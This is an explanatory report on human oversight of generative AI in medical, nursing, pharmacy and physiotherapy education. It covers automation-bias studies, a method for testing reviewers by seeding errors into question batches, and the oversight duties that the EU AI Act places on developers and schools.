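# Human oversight of generative AI in clinical and health professional education

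## How health professional programmes use generative AI and what overseeing it means

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Schools of medicine, nursing, pharmacy and the allied health professions, such as physiotherapy, use it to write teaching material, and some also give students tools that reply to them directly. Human oversight means arrangements for identified people to check, limit, correct or stop what an AI system does. Nearly every guideline on AI in health education calls for it. The phrase covers very different jobs, from a lecturer checking a quiz to a committee deciding whether the school should buy a chatbot, and a programme can do one well while neglecting the rest.

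Most of the tools use large language models. A company trains such a model on a very large body of text by having it predict which fragment of a word comes next and adjusting its internal numbers when the prediction is off. Further training then rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate as good. When a student types a question, the model calculates how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure does not check the finished sentence against the facts. The models are often right because true statements are often the likely ones, but they can produce a wrong drug dose as fluently as the right one.

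Output that sounds plausible but is false or invented is usually called hallucination. *Generative artificial intelligence in medical education* (Xie, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) reviews studies in which models listed publications that do not exist, or got the authors and journals wrong, even when the answer itself was moderately accurate. Some tools reduce the risk with retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up passages in chosen documents, such as the course textbook, and instructs the model to answer from them. The model still composes the answer fragment by fragment and can go beyond what the passages support. The review's literature search ended in February 2026, so the models in those studies are older than the ones students use now, and error rates today may well be lower.

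High exam scores are a poor guide to how well language models will perform in teaching, which mostly involves open questions. In one study that Xie and colleagues cite, the models' scores fell by 39% on average when researchers tested the same knowledge with open questions instead of multiple choice, a much larger drop than human candidates showed.

### How many students and staff use it

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates across all subject areas in December 2025 and found that 95% used AI in some way and 94% had used it in preparing assessed work. Only 38% said that their institution supplied AI tools, so much of this use probably takes place in accounts that no university controls.

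Surveys inside health faculties give somewhat lower figures, perhaps partly because they are older. Ninomiya, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Current Status of Generative Artificial Intelligence Utilization in Medical Education*, found that 82.1% of students and 73.4% of staff in the medical faculty of Oita University in Japan, which includes a nursing school, had used generative AI by spring 2025. Oleribe, Sabado and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and use in teaching and training healthcare professionals*, surveyed a Californian university in early 2025, mostly its college of health and nursing. There, 91.1% of staff and 81.4% of students had used it, a difference that was not statistically significant, and 7.9% of staff and students combined had received any formal training. Each survey covers a single institution, and people who already like the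 tools are more likely to respond.

How often people use chatbots is more informative than whether they have ever used one. *Integrating generative AI into physiotherapy education* compares two surveys at one school, where daily use rose from 13% of respondents in 2024 to 57% in 2025. The school was adding the tools to its curriculum, which may explain part of the rise. For *AI Tool Use Among Osteopathic Medical Students*, Brody (2026) asked American students to log their study time every three days for three weeks. On average, they spent 19% of it using AI. The figure was about 31% for students in their clinical years and 16% for those still in the classroom. Only 71 of the 1,332 students she invited took part, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

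### What programmes use it for

Writing exam questions is probably the most common use among teachers. In the survey in *Faculty Perspectives on AI Integration in Anatomy Education*, 19 of the 30 anatomy teachers in the United Arab Emirates who responded had used generative AI to write quiz or exam questions. Xie and colleagues describe a pilot in which a model wrote clinical pathology questions directly from the lecture slides. They also report that GPT-4-era models can write questions as clear and relevant as those written by people, provided an expert oversees the work.

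Generative AI can also help teachers with written cases, the short patient stories that students discuss in groups. A medical teacher interviewed for *AI Integration in Undergraduate Medical Education* called ChatGPT an assistant for writing them. The work is often to adapt an existing case. In *Applied insights for using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Faculty Development*, Sánchez-Mendiola, Anakin and colleagues (2026) suggest having a model rework a case so that a different profession takes the lead or the patient lives far from a hospital.

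AI tutors answer students' questions at any hour. One anaesthesiology course added a teaching assistant built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Xie and colleagues reported that its students gained more short-term knowledge than those who had traditional teaching alone, though the gain may not have lasted.

Simulated patients let students practise interviews. In *The Educator-in-the-Loop*, Gheihman, Li and colleagues (2026) present their own example, a free platform called TEACHABLE. The student types or speaks to a patient, asks for examination findings and test results, and writes an assessment and a plan. Nursing schools use similar conversations to let students rehearse talking with patients, according to *A Meta-synthesis of nursing students' experiences with generative artificial intelligence-assisted learning*.

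Feedback is the use closest to judging the student. The Sisu Athwala platform gives students personalised comments on their exam performance. Expert mentors validated the comments, and students liked the platform. TEACHABLE also gives students a score and written comments as soon as they submit a plan.

### Two distinctions that decide what a check can do

Exam questions, cases, slides and handouts are fixed material, made once and then distributed. AI tutors, simulated patients and feedback systems are student-facing tools, which produce new output for each student during use. A school can require pre-release review of fixed material, in which a qualified person checks and approves it before any student sees it. Nobody can review an AI tutor's replies in advance, because it generates them in response to what the student asks.

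Many products combine fixed material with responses generated live. On TEACHABLE, specialists write the cases and peers review them before they go online, but the model generates the patient's answers and the comments on the student's plan during the session. Faculty review therefore covers the cases but not these responses, which is presumably why Gheihman and colleagues list continuing quality monitoring alongside peer review. A school told that a product's content is "faculty-reviewed" should ask which parts were reviewed.

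The other distinction is between formative feedback and summative assessment, which differ in how much depends on the output. Formative feedback is meant to help a student improve and does not count towards a grade. Summative assessment counts towards a grade, progression to the next year or the qualification itself. A poor comment on a practice essay can mislead a student, but a teacher may still correct it later. A wrong mark in a final examination may hold back a competent student or allow an unsafe one to pass. Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues accept AI as a drafting aid but hold that it should not replace human judgement in high-stakes educational decisions, particularly those about assessment and progression.

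The two distinctions are independent. Final examination questions are fixed material with summative consequences, so a school can check them thoroughly and has good reason to. A practice tutor is student-facing and formative. A simulated patient in a graded examination is both student-facing and summative, which makes it difficult to oversee because candidates are graded on their responses to slightly different output.

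### Why errors matter more in health education

Errors learned from a chatbot can do more harm in health education than in other subjects, because a pharmacy student who learns a wrong dose may one day dispense it. Gheihman and colleagues use "mis-skilling" to mean that learners adopt errors or biases from an AI system, and "never-skilling" to mean that they fail to become competent in the first place. They treat both as risks that others have warned of, and there is still little data on how often either happens.

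An error in teaching can reach a patient quickly, because health students work with patients long before they graduate. *Health Professional Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence During Clinical Placements* (Kotzki, Massonnet Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of students of medicine, nursing, pharmacy, midwifery and physiotherapy at a French university in the summer of 2025. Of the 388 who replied, 52.6% had used generative AI on placement. More than three-quarters of those users had looked up information with it, and nearly a quarter had entered details that could identify a patient at least once. The response rate was 8.5%, so the true share of users could be much higher or lower. Use also seems to differ by profession. *A scoping review of the use of generative artificial intelligence tools* draws on studies in which pharmacy and midwifery students relied heavily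 on the tools for information about diseases and drugs, while medical students were unlikely to use them that way in a clinical setting.

Learners are also badly placed to catch the errors themselves, because judging an explanation of heart failure takes much of the knowledge the explanation is supposed to give. Stephenson and Armstrong describe an experiment in which researchers gave medical students virtual patients to diagnose under four conditions: the cases alone, with feedback from lecturers, with AI support but no feedback, or with AI support and feedback from both the AI tool and lecturers. Students with AI support and both kinds of feedback did best. Those with AI support alone scored lowest and were the most confident. The account gives neither scores nor numbers of students, so the size of the effect is unknown, but low skill combined with high confidence would stop a student from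 asking for help.

In most countries, a regulator licenses a new nurse or doctor largely because a recognised school has certified that person as competent. Many countries also require a national examination, but it tests only a sample of knowledge and a few skills. The regulator relies on the school to have watched the graduate do things like take a history on a ward. If AI wrote the school's examinations or scored its practice consultations, the reliability of that certification depends partly on how well someone checked the AI.

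### Who oversees, and in what way

The teacher makes or chooses the material and usually knows the subject best. A course director is responsible for a whole module or programme and can require teachers to follow a procedure. The school buys or licenses the tools and sets the rules, which makes it the deployer, the body that uses an AI system. The developer makes the system, and there may be two developers, one that trained the language model and another that built an AI tutor on top of it. Accreditors inspect schools and decide whether to recognise their qualifications. Some of the guidance from accreditors and legislators is binding and some is only advisory. Students see an AI tutor's replies first and are often the only people who see them.

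On placement, a clinical supervisor, who is a licensed professional, also oversees the student's work with patients. In the French system that Kotzki and colleagues describe, supervisors validate key care and documentation tasks, which gives them a chance to catch an AI error before it enters a patient's record. Supervisors often use AI themselves. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), more than 80% of the American physicians who responded use AI in their professional work. With so many people involved, it is not obvious who is responsible for an error.

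Writers on AI tend to describe the work of all these people as keeping a "human in the loop". Gheihman and colleagues define a human-in-the-loop system as one that needs human interaction to complete a task, whether someone works with the system directly or reviews its output. A student using a chatbot alone would meet that definition. Gheihman and colleagues want an "educator-in-the-loop" for this field, which identifies the right person but not what that person does. There are three possibilities.

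A person can approve each output before it takes effect, for example by reviewing an exam question before release or reading an AI-drafted comment before sending it to the student. Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues illustrate this with an invented faculty that allows AI only for low-risk drafting, reviews every draft before use and gives the programme lead final approval. This method can stop an error before it reaches anyone, but staff must spend time on every item, so their workload grows with the amount of material the software produces.

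Once an AI tutor is running, staff supervise it by reading a sample of its conversations, following up complaints, changing its instructions when it goes wrong and switching it off if necessary. At least one student has usually seen a faulty reply before staff find it, so they aim to find errors soon, correct them with the students who saw them and keep them from recurring.

Institutions also exercise oversight earlier and at a higher level, when they decide whether to use a system at all. The figures look best for this form of oversight. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) surveyed medical schools in the United States and Canada in 2024 and 2025. According to its *Generative AI in Academic Medicine* (2025), 74% had a formal programme to review and approve AI tools, and 69% had policies or guidelines on AI in education. Review committees look at security, privacy, ethics and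 performance, often through the school's existing IT oversight. They can keep out a bad product, but they don't check what an approved tool later tells a particular student. The AAMC separately lists the capacity to audit AI outputs among the things schools should establish beyond their policies.

For fixed material, a school can use all three forms of oversight: deciding whether to adopt the tool, approving each output, and supervising its use afterwards. With an AI tutor or simulated patient, it can hardly approve each reply without defeating the tool's purpose, so oversight depends entirely on the adoption decision and later supervision.

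## What separates meaningful oversight from a formality

Oversight is meaningful when the person doing it can notice an error and has the knowledge, time and authority to act on it. Oversight is nominal when it is documented but would rarely change an outcome. A school can vote on every tool, have a lecturer sign off every question and read samples of an AI tutor's conversations, and still let most errors through. Meaningful and nominal oversight produce the same signatures, so an inspector who sees only the paperwork can't tell which one a school has.

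### A lecturer with 300 questions

Suppose a school asks a pharmacology lecturer to approve 300 AI-written multiple-choice questions in one afternoon. Working four hours without a break, the lecturer would have 48 seconds per question to read a clinical case and five options, work out the right answer, compare it with the one the software marked as right, check that no other option is defensible, and read the explanation that students will see. At a modest five minutes each, the batch would take 25 hours. For comparison, *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites a simulation in which clinicians needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit a single note.

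Reviewers are also more likely to approve a question when they are short of time. Approving it takes one click, while rejecting it means explaining the fault and perhaps writing a replacement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort.

If the lecturer has two weeks but specialises in heart drugs, the extra time helps with the 80 questions on antibiotics for children only if the lecturer looks things up or asks a colleague. Knowledge of the tool matters too. Someone who knows that language models invent references will search for the cited article, while someone who doesn't may take a full citation, with volume and page numbers, as a sign of care.

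The lecturer must also be able to see the material needed to judge the questions. If the screen shows a question without the lecture slide it is based on, the lecturer cannot spot a mismatch between them. Other faults show up only when the whole set is compared with the syllabus. For example, the 300 questions may all be correct, but none may ask about dosing in kidney failure. *For the record* points out that omissions in clinical notes may be particularly hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

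A policy can easily give a lecturer the authority to reject AI-generated questions, but that authority is hard to use when a deadline is close. Suppose the lecturer rejects 90 questions on the Friday before a Monday test. If the course director uses them anyway, or if everyone knows that no other questions exist, the lecturer has no real power to reject them. An old question bank or permission to postpone the test would provide that power.

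Having more of one condition does not make up for lacking another. A professor with unlimited time cannot find a wrong dose if they see only a summary score, and a junior tutor's finding it does not help if the tutor cannot block its release. Where Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies, it requires overseers to have similar abilities, such as understanding a system's limits and overriding its output, as Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*.

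### The reasoning behind human review

Guidelines rarely explain why human review should be enough. The implied argument is that AI output contains errors that matter, but a qualified person can detect them and will then act, so human review makes the use of AI acceptable. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, calls a version of this reasoning in American government policy "intuitive and politically reassuring", but doubts it.

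There is a fair case for concentrating expert review on doses, diagnoses and marked answers. A clumsy sentence in a handout harms nobody, so requiring experts to read everything wastes some of their time. But even if AI errors are becoming rarer, that is a weak reason to relax review, because rare errors are harder to catch when a reviewer who has just approved a hundred sound questions expects the next one to be sound.

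*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up this kind of trust. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped considerably, but even very experienced readers rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong by design, so the figures don't carry over directly to a real product.

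### Whether qualified people find the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, and several recent experiments have tested for it in clinicians working with generative AI.

Biro and colleagues' 2025 study probably set the task closest to a lecturer's. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them, and four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reported that 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately correct the errors, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited. Only one physician sent no faulty replies, Medical Economics reported. Yet 75% of the participants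 considered the drafts safe. A school's reviewers would probably also say their checking works if asked, even when they miss errors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The trial gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to work through six written cases, with the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Blinded physicians scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning, which averaged 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the average for the flawed-advice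 group includes some who never looked at the errors.

The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may be help that the second group missed rather than harm from the bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that did include a baseline. Wrong AI advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy significantly below what they managed unaided. The review also reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check, and that showing the AI's reasons does not consistently help and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers.

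Citations can have a similar effect. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a retrieval-augmented generation tool that cites its sources. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw the tool's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The tool led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones.

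The 48 decisions in which the physician started with the right answer and the tool was wrong are more relevant to oversight. Physicians who saw no support for the tool's answer in the citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one citation supported the tool kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and since the physicians judged the support themselves, some of the wrong answers may have been more convincing than others. Still, a lecturer who checks that a question has a source, without reading the passage to see whether it supports the question, has some reason to worry.

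There is also good evidence in favour of using AI assistance. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with help from an AI model that interprets tissue images. A wrong unaided diagnosis became a right one in 9.1% of these readings, and more diagnoses improved than worsened. But a favourable average can hide a poor rate of catching the AI's mistakes, as it did in the dermatology study.

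*For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review may have worked so much better there than with the patient messages because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, while a language model's errors read smoothly. The clinician who dictated a note also knows what it should contain. By that reasoning, a lecturer will review questions on their own lecture better than company-supplied questions on a related topic.

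### Whether they act on what they find

A reviewer can have every fact needed to reject an output and still let it stand. Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos tested this on 1,339 working teachers in Greece and published the results in June 2026. They showed the teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score, randomly labelled as coming from an AI system or another teacher. According to the technology news site Silicon Canals, four of the five parts had a tick and the work was worth eight points, but the score was five. The teachers could find the mistake by adding up the points on the screen.

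Teachers were more likely to accept an unfair grade when they believed an AI had given it, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. The work and the score were the same, so the difference must come from who they thought had graded it. The participants taught in schools rather than in clinical education, and the unfair grade was always too low. But teachers mark work routinely, and checking the grade required no specialist knowledge.

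Courage and workload probably matter as much as belief. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists the factors that psychologists connect with automation bias, including tiredness, conscientiousness, training, screen design, workload, task complexity and whether the person must answer for the result. The developer controls the screen design, but most of the other factors depend on the school, which sets the hours and decides what happens to a lecturer who says no.

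Correcting AI output properly can also take up the time that AI was meant to save. *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (Patient Care Online, 2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care practices, which found that AI drafts often missed the clinical context and could in some cases add to clinicians' editing work. If a department has already cut staff hours because it expected savings, its reviewers have a reason to check less closely.

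### How much training helps

Training is the usual remedy, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. Every physician in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. Flawed advice still lowered their scores substantially. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so it does not show whether the course reduced the damage.

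Megalokonomou told EducationHQ that, in the Greek experiment, the teachers one would expect to be the most capable and critical users of AI were the most likely to defer to a harsh AI grade. She advises showing people when their own judgement is likely to fail and helping them build the habit of pushing back, because telling them that AI can be wrong isn't enough. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly worry that developers will treat a legal duty to make overseers aware of automation bias as a duty to send them a notice.

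Knowledge of the subject seems to protect reviewers more than knowledge of AI does. The mammogram study supports this, and *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a marked protective effect from more advanced radiology training, though in only 20 residents. Schools that assign checking to their most junior staff may therefore get weaker oversight.

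Cues at the moment of decision seem to help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score from three language models of different families, shown with a red, amber or green light. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the cues together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

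Warnings can also make people too distrustful. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people who learn to distrust a system may reject its correct output. In a teaching department, that would mean lecturers rewriting good questions and perhaps introducing errors.

### When a promise of review makes a bad tool acceptable

Human review may be better than no check even if reviewers often miss errors. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, acknowledge that overseers may rely too much on the system or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it. They conclude that the extra safeguard still seems preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view.

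Ben Green, who studies the regulation of algorithms, argues that this safeguard can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies require. Second, by relying on that oversight, the policies legitimize faulty and controversial algorithms without addressing their basic problems.

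A promise of oversight could lead a health faculty to buy a flawed AI tutor. For example, a committee hesitates over a tutor that gave several wrong doses in its trial, then approves the purchase after someone proposes adding the line "all use is subject to faculty oversight". Nobody has asked which faculty members will read the conversations, how many they will read or whether they would notice a wrong dose. Without the promise of oversight, the committee might have rejected the product or demanded a better one. In that case, students are worse off than if the school had no oversight policy, and when a wrong dose comes to light, the lecturer named on the form is the easiest person to blame.

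Green's argument applies to schools with some qualifications. It concerns government decisions about people, which officials may have to review quickly and with incomplete information, whereas a lecturer checking a handout can open the textbook, ask a colleague and come back the next day. The speech-recognition study also suggests that review can remove most errors when the reviewer knows what the text should contain. So the claim that people can't oversee AI is too strong for fixed material. Green also proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an institution should have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and this proposal still applies to schools.

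### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

We have assumed so far that the reviewer knows better than the AI, but a Microsoft AI study found that its diagnostic system was more accurate than generalist physicians on simulated cases. In the study, reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), both asked questions and ordered tests. The system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. If those physicians reviewed the system's answers and overruled it whenever they disagreed, they would make the results worse.

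*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early trial of doctors working with AI, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did better on its own. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises later trials in which AI did improve physicians' performance, but physicians using AI still did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

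These results are about diagnosis. A lecturer reviewing questions has an easier task than a generalist facing a rare disease, because the lecturer usually specialises in the topic and can compare the question with a source. Checking an answer against a guideline is also often simpler than finding the answer. But it would be unwise to justify review only on the grounds that humans are more accurate than AI, because that may no longer be true in many subjects and is unlikely to become true again.

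A clinician who is less accurate than a model can still be a useful check on it if the two make errors on different cases. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, give an invented example of 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. The model makes fewer errors in total, 75 against the clinician's 95, but the clinician is right in 60 of the 75 cases the model gets wrong.

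How much of this benefit the institution gets depends on how it handles disagreements between the clinician and the model. Always siding with the clinician leaves 95 errors, and always siding with the model leaves 75. Reducing errors further requires someone who can tell which of them is right, and at best leaves the 15 cases that both got wrong. Amoei and colleagues would therefore send disagreements to a second clinician who judges independently. In the example, that means at least 140 of the 1,000 cases, which is a lot of extra work but far less than a second reading of everything. Some cases are hard for both clinician and model, since they would be wrong together in only about 7 cases if their errors were unrelated.

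The benefit also depends on the reviewer forming a view before seeing the model's answer. In one trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, and in 3% when it answered first. People also shift towards the model's answer, as the dermatologists did. For exam questions, an easy precaution is to hide the marked answer until the reviewer has chosen one. A second AI model may add less than a human checker, because Amoei and colleagues also cite a comparison on 2,133 cases in which models' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from each other's.

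A reviewer who is no more accurate than the model can still catch questions that are right in general but wrong for the course. American guidelines put the threshold for high blood pressure at 130/80 and British guidelines at 140/90, so the correct answer to a question about a patient at 135/85 depends on where the student will practise. Someone also has to know that the students haven't yet covered kidney disease, or that the local hospital stocks a different insulin pen. Giving the model the school's syllabus and local protocols would help, but someone would still have to notice when a protocol had changed.

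Corrêa and colleagues add accountability and attention to circumstances. A person can answer for a decision and make amends, whereas an AI system has no legal personality. To illustrate attention to circumstances, they describe a student whose work keeps falling short. A teacher who talks to the student may discover a learning disability or caring duties at home and can offer extra time or support, while a system that applies fixed standards would only record another low mark.

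Accountability is the weakest of these arguments on its own. Naming a person who cannot judge the output gives students someone to complain to but does not protect them, and it reproduces the problem Green describes. The arguments from local fit and individual circumstances are stronger, but they support a narrower role for reviewers than most policies describe. When a model has been shown to be more accurate than the available reviewers, a school would do better to ask them whether the material suits the course than to ask for general approval, and to send factual disagreements to a specialist.

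### Testing a reviewer with planted errors

A department can measure whether its oversight works, but in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), Megalokonomou observes that people tend to assume the answer instead of testing it. Langer and colleagues contrast a checklist with an empirical test. The checklist records whether the overseer has had training and whether a stop button exists. The test measures how often overseers given faulty output detect it and step in. The checklist takes little effort, but the lecturer with 300 questions could pass it.

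The simplest empirical test of a review process copies the design that Biro and colleagues used. Someone other than the reviewer plants errors in some of the questions in a batch and keeps a list of them. The errors should be of kinds that matter, such as a tenfold dosing error, a wrong answer marked as correct, an invented reference or a missing contraindication. The usual reviewer then checks the batch to the usual deadline, because a test under ideal conditions wouldn't measure how well review works in practice. Afterwards, the person who planted the errors counts how many the reviewer caught and removes the rest before any student sees them.

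Suppose the colleague plants 20 errors among 200 questions, and the reviewer catches 14 of them (70%) along with 21 genuine errors. If genuine errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones, the reviewer has caught about 70% of those too. The batch therefore contained about 21 ÷ 0.7 = 30 genuine errors, of which about nine remain. Software engineers have long used this calculation, known as error seeding, to estimate how many bugs remain in a program.

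Planting 20 errors gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 14 of them, the 95% confidence interval is about 48% to 85%, so about 4 to 23 genuine errors could remain in the batch. With 100 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval narrows to between 60% and 78%. A single department could reach 100 by combining results over several terms. Planting errors is still more efficient than waiting for natural ones. Amoei and colleagues calculate that when a serious outcome occurs in about 1% of cases, an audit needs about 1,000 cases to expect ten such outcomes.

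The colleague should also count the sound questions that the reviewer rejected, because someone who rejects everything catches every planted error but is useless as a reviewer. The colleague should then check whether any rejected questions still reached students. If the reviewer flagged a wrong dose and students received the question anyway, the reviewer knew enough to catch the error but lacked the authority to stop it.

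Planted errors are limited to mistakes that someone has thought of, and they may be more obvious than the model's own. Reusing errors that earlier reviewers missed makes the test more realistic. Reviewers who know that a test is under way will probably read more carefully than usual. It seems fairest to tell staff that planted errors will appear during the year without saying when, and to use the results to change workloads before judging individuals. Langer and colleagues add that such tests take expertise and money, that results from one setting may not transfer to another, and that it is unclear how often to repeat them. It makes sense to repeat them when there is a new version of the model or a change of reviewer.

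The method also works for an AI tutor that is already in use. A colleague can add invented conversations with known faults to the sample that staff review each week, then record how many the reviewers notice and how long they take to respond.

Before running the test, a school should decide what share of the errors reviewers must catch, because almost any result can look acceptable once the questions are due. If the reviewer catches too few, the school can shrink the batch, show the source beside each question or add a second reader, and then repeat the test. If reviewers still catch too few errors, the school cannot oversee this use of the tool and has a reason to stop it.

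## Which oversight requirements bind programmes and which only advise

None of the main rules and guidelines on AI in health education requires a school to test its reviewers with planted errors. Most call for human oversight in a sentence or two, and several are only advisory. If a school breaks the law, a public authority can fine it or order it to stop using a system. An accreditor can withdraw recognition from a programme that does not meet its standards. A professional association can do none of these things, although a school may adopt the association's principles as its own policy.

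### What European law already requires

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. It binds schools in the European Union and the developers that supply them, wherever those developers are based. Its human oversight rules do not apply to education yet, but some lighter duties do.

One of these is about AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI competently. From February 2025, the Act required developers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had enough of it. The AI Omnibus, an amendment published in July 2026, weakened this duty. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, schools must now support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A short course for lecturers would probably be enough to comply, even though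 the trial in Pakistan suggests that trained people still follow bad advice.

Transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Piñeiro (2026) explains in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that they are meant to help people recognise when they are interacting with an AI system. A student who talks to a simulated patient should therefore know that it is software. An AI tutor that identifies itself as AI meets this requirement even if it then gives a wrong dose.

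### What overseers of high-risk systems must be able to do

The Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, meaning those intended for uses it lists as needing strict controls. The Omnibus postponed this requirement for the listed uses in education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that developers need. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared by then.

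Article 14 sets out the developer's part. The developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the developer must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

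- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

If a system marks short written answers, the lecturer overseeing it should be able to tell why an answer lost marks, change the mark and stop the marking if the system misreads a whole group of answers.

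Article 26 requires the school, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The school must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must also tell students when the system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. If the school has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the supervising authority.

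Together, the two articles cover most of what makes oversight meaningful. They explicitly require the people overseeing AI to have knowledge and authority. Neither mentions time, but a school that gave one lecturer an afternoon to check 300 machine-marked papers would struggle to argue that it had supported the lecturer properly.

Article 27 also requires public bodies and certain other deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. The assessment must describe the human oversight measures. A public medical school would therefore have to put its oversight arrangements in writing and send the assessment results to the supervising authority. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027 and that deployers will have to use the final version.

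It is hard to predict how strictly authorities will enforce these duties. Member states had to name their supervising authorities by August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum found in summer 2026 that several still had not.

### When a practice tutor becomes high-risk

A list called Annex III sets out the high-risk uses, and its third point deals with education. It covers systems intended to

- decide on admission or assign people to institutions and programmes;
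- evaluate learning outcomes;
- assess what level of education a person will receive or be able to access;
- monitor students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how the Commission reads this list. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December, and the amended Act gives it until August 2027 to do so. The final version will also be advisory. The introductory chapter, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

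Under the draft, whether a teaching tool is high-risk usually depends on whether its output contributes to a summative assessment. A system is high-risk if it determines a final grade or an intermediate grade that counts towards it. Systems that only give feedback during learning are not high-risk, and the European Commission gives tutoring systems with personalised feedback as an example.

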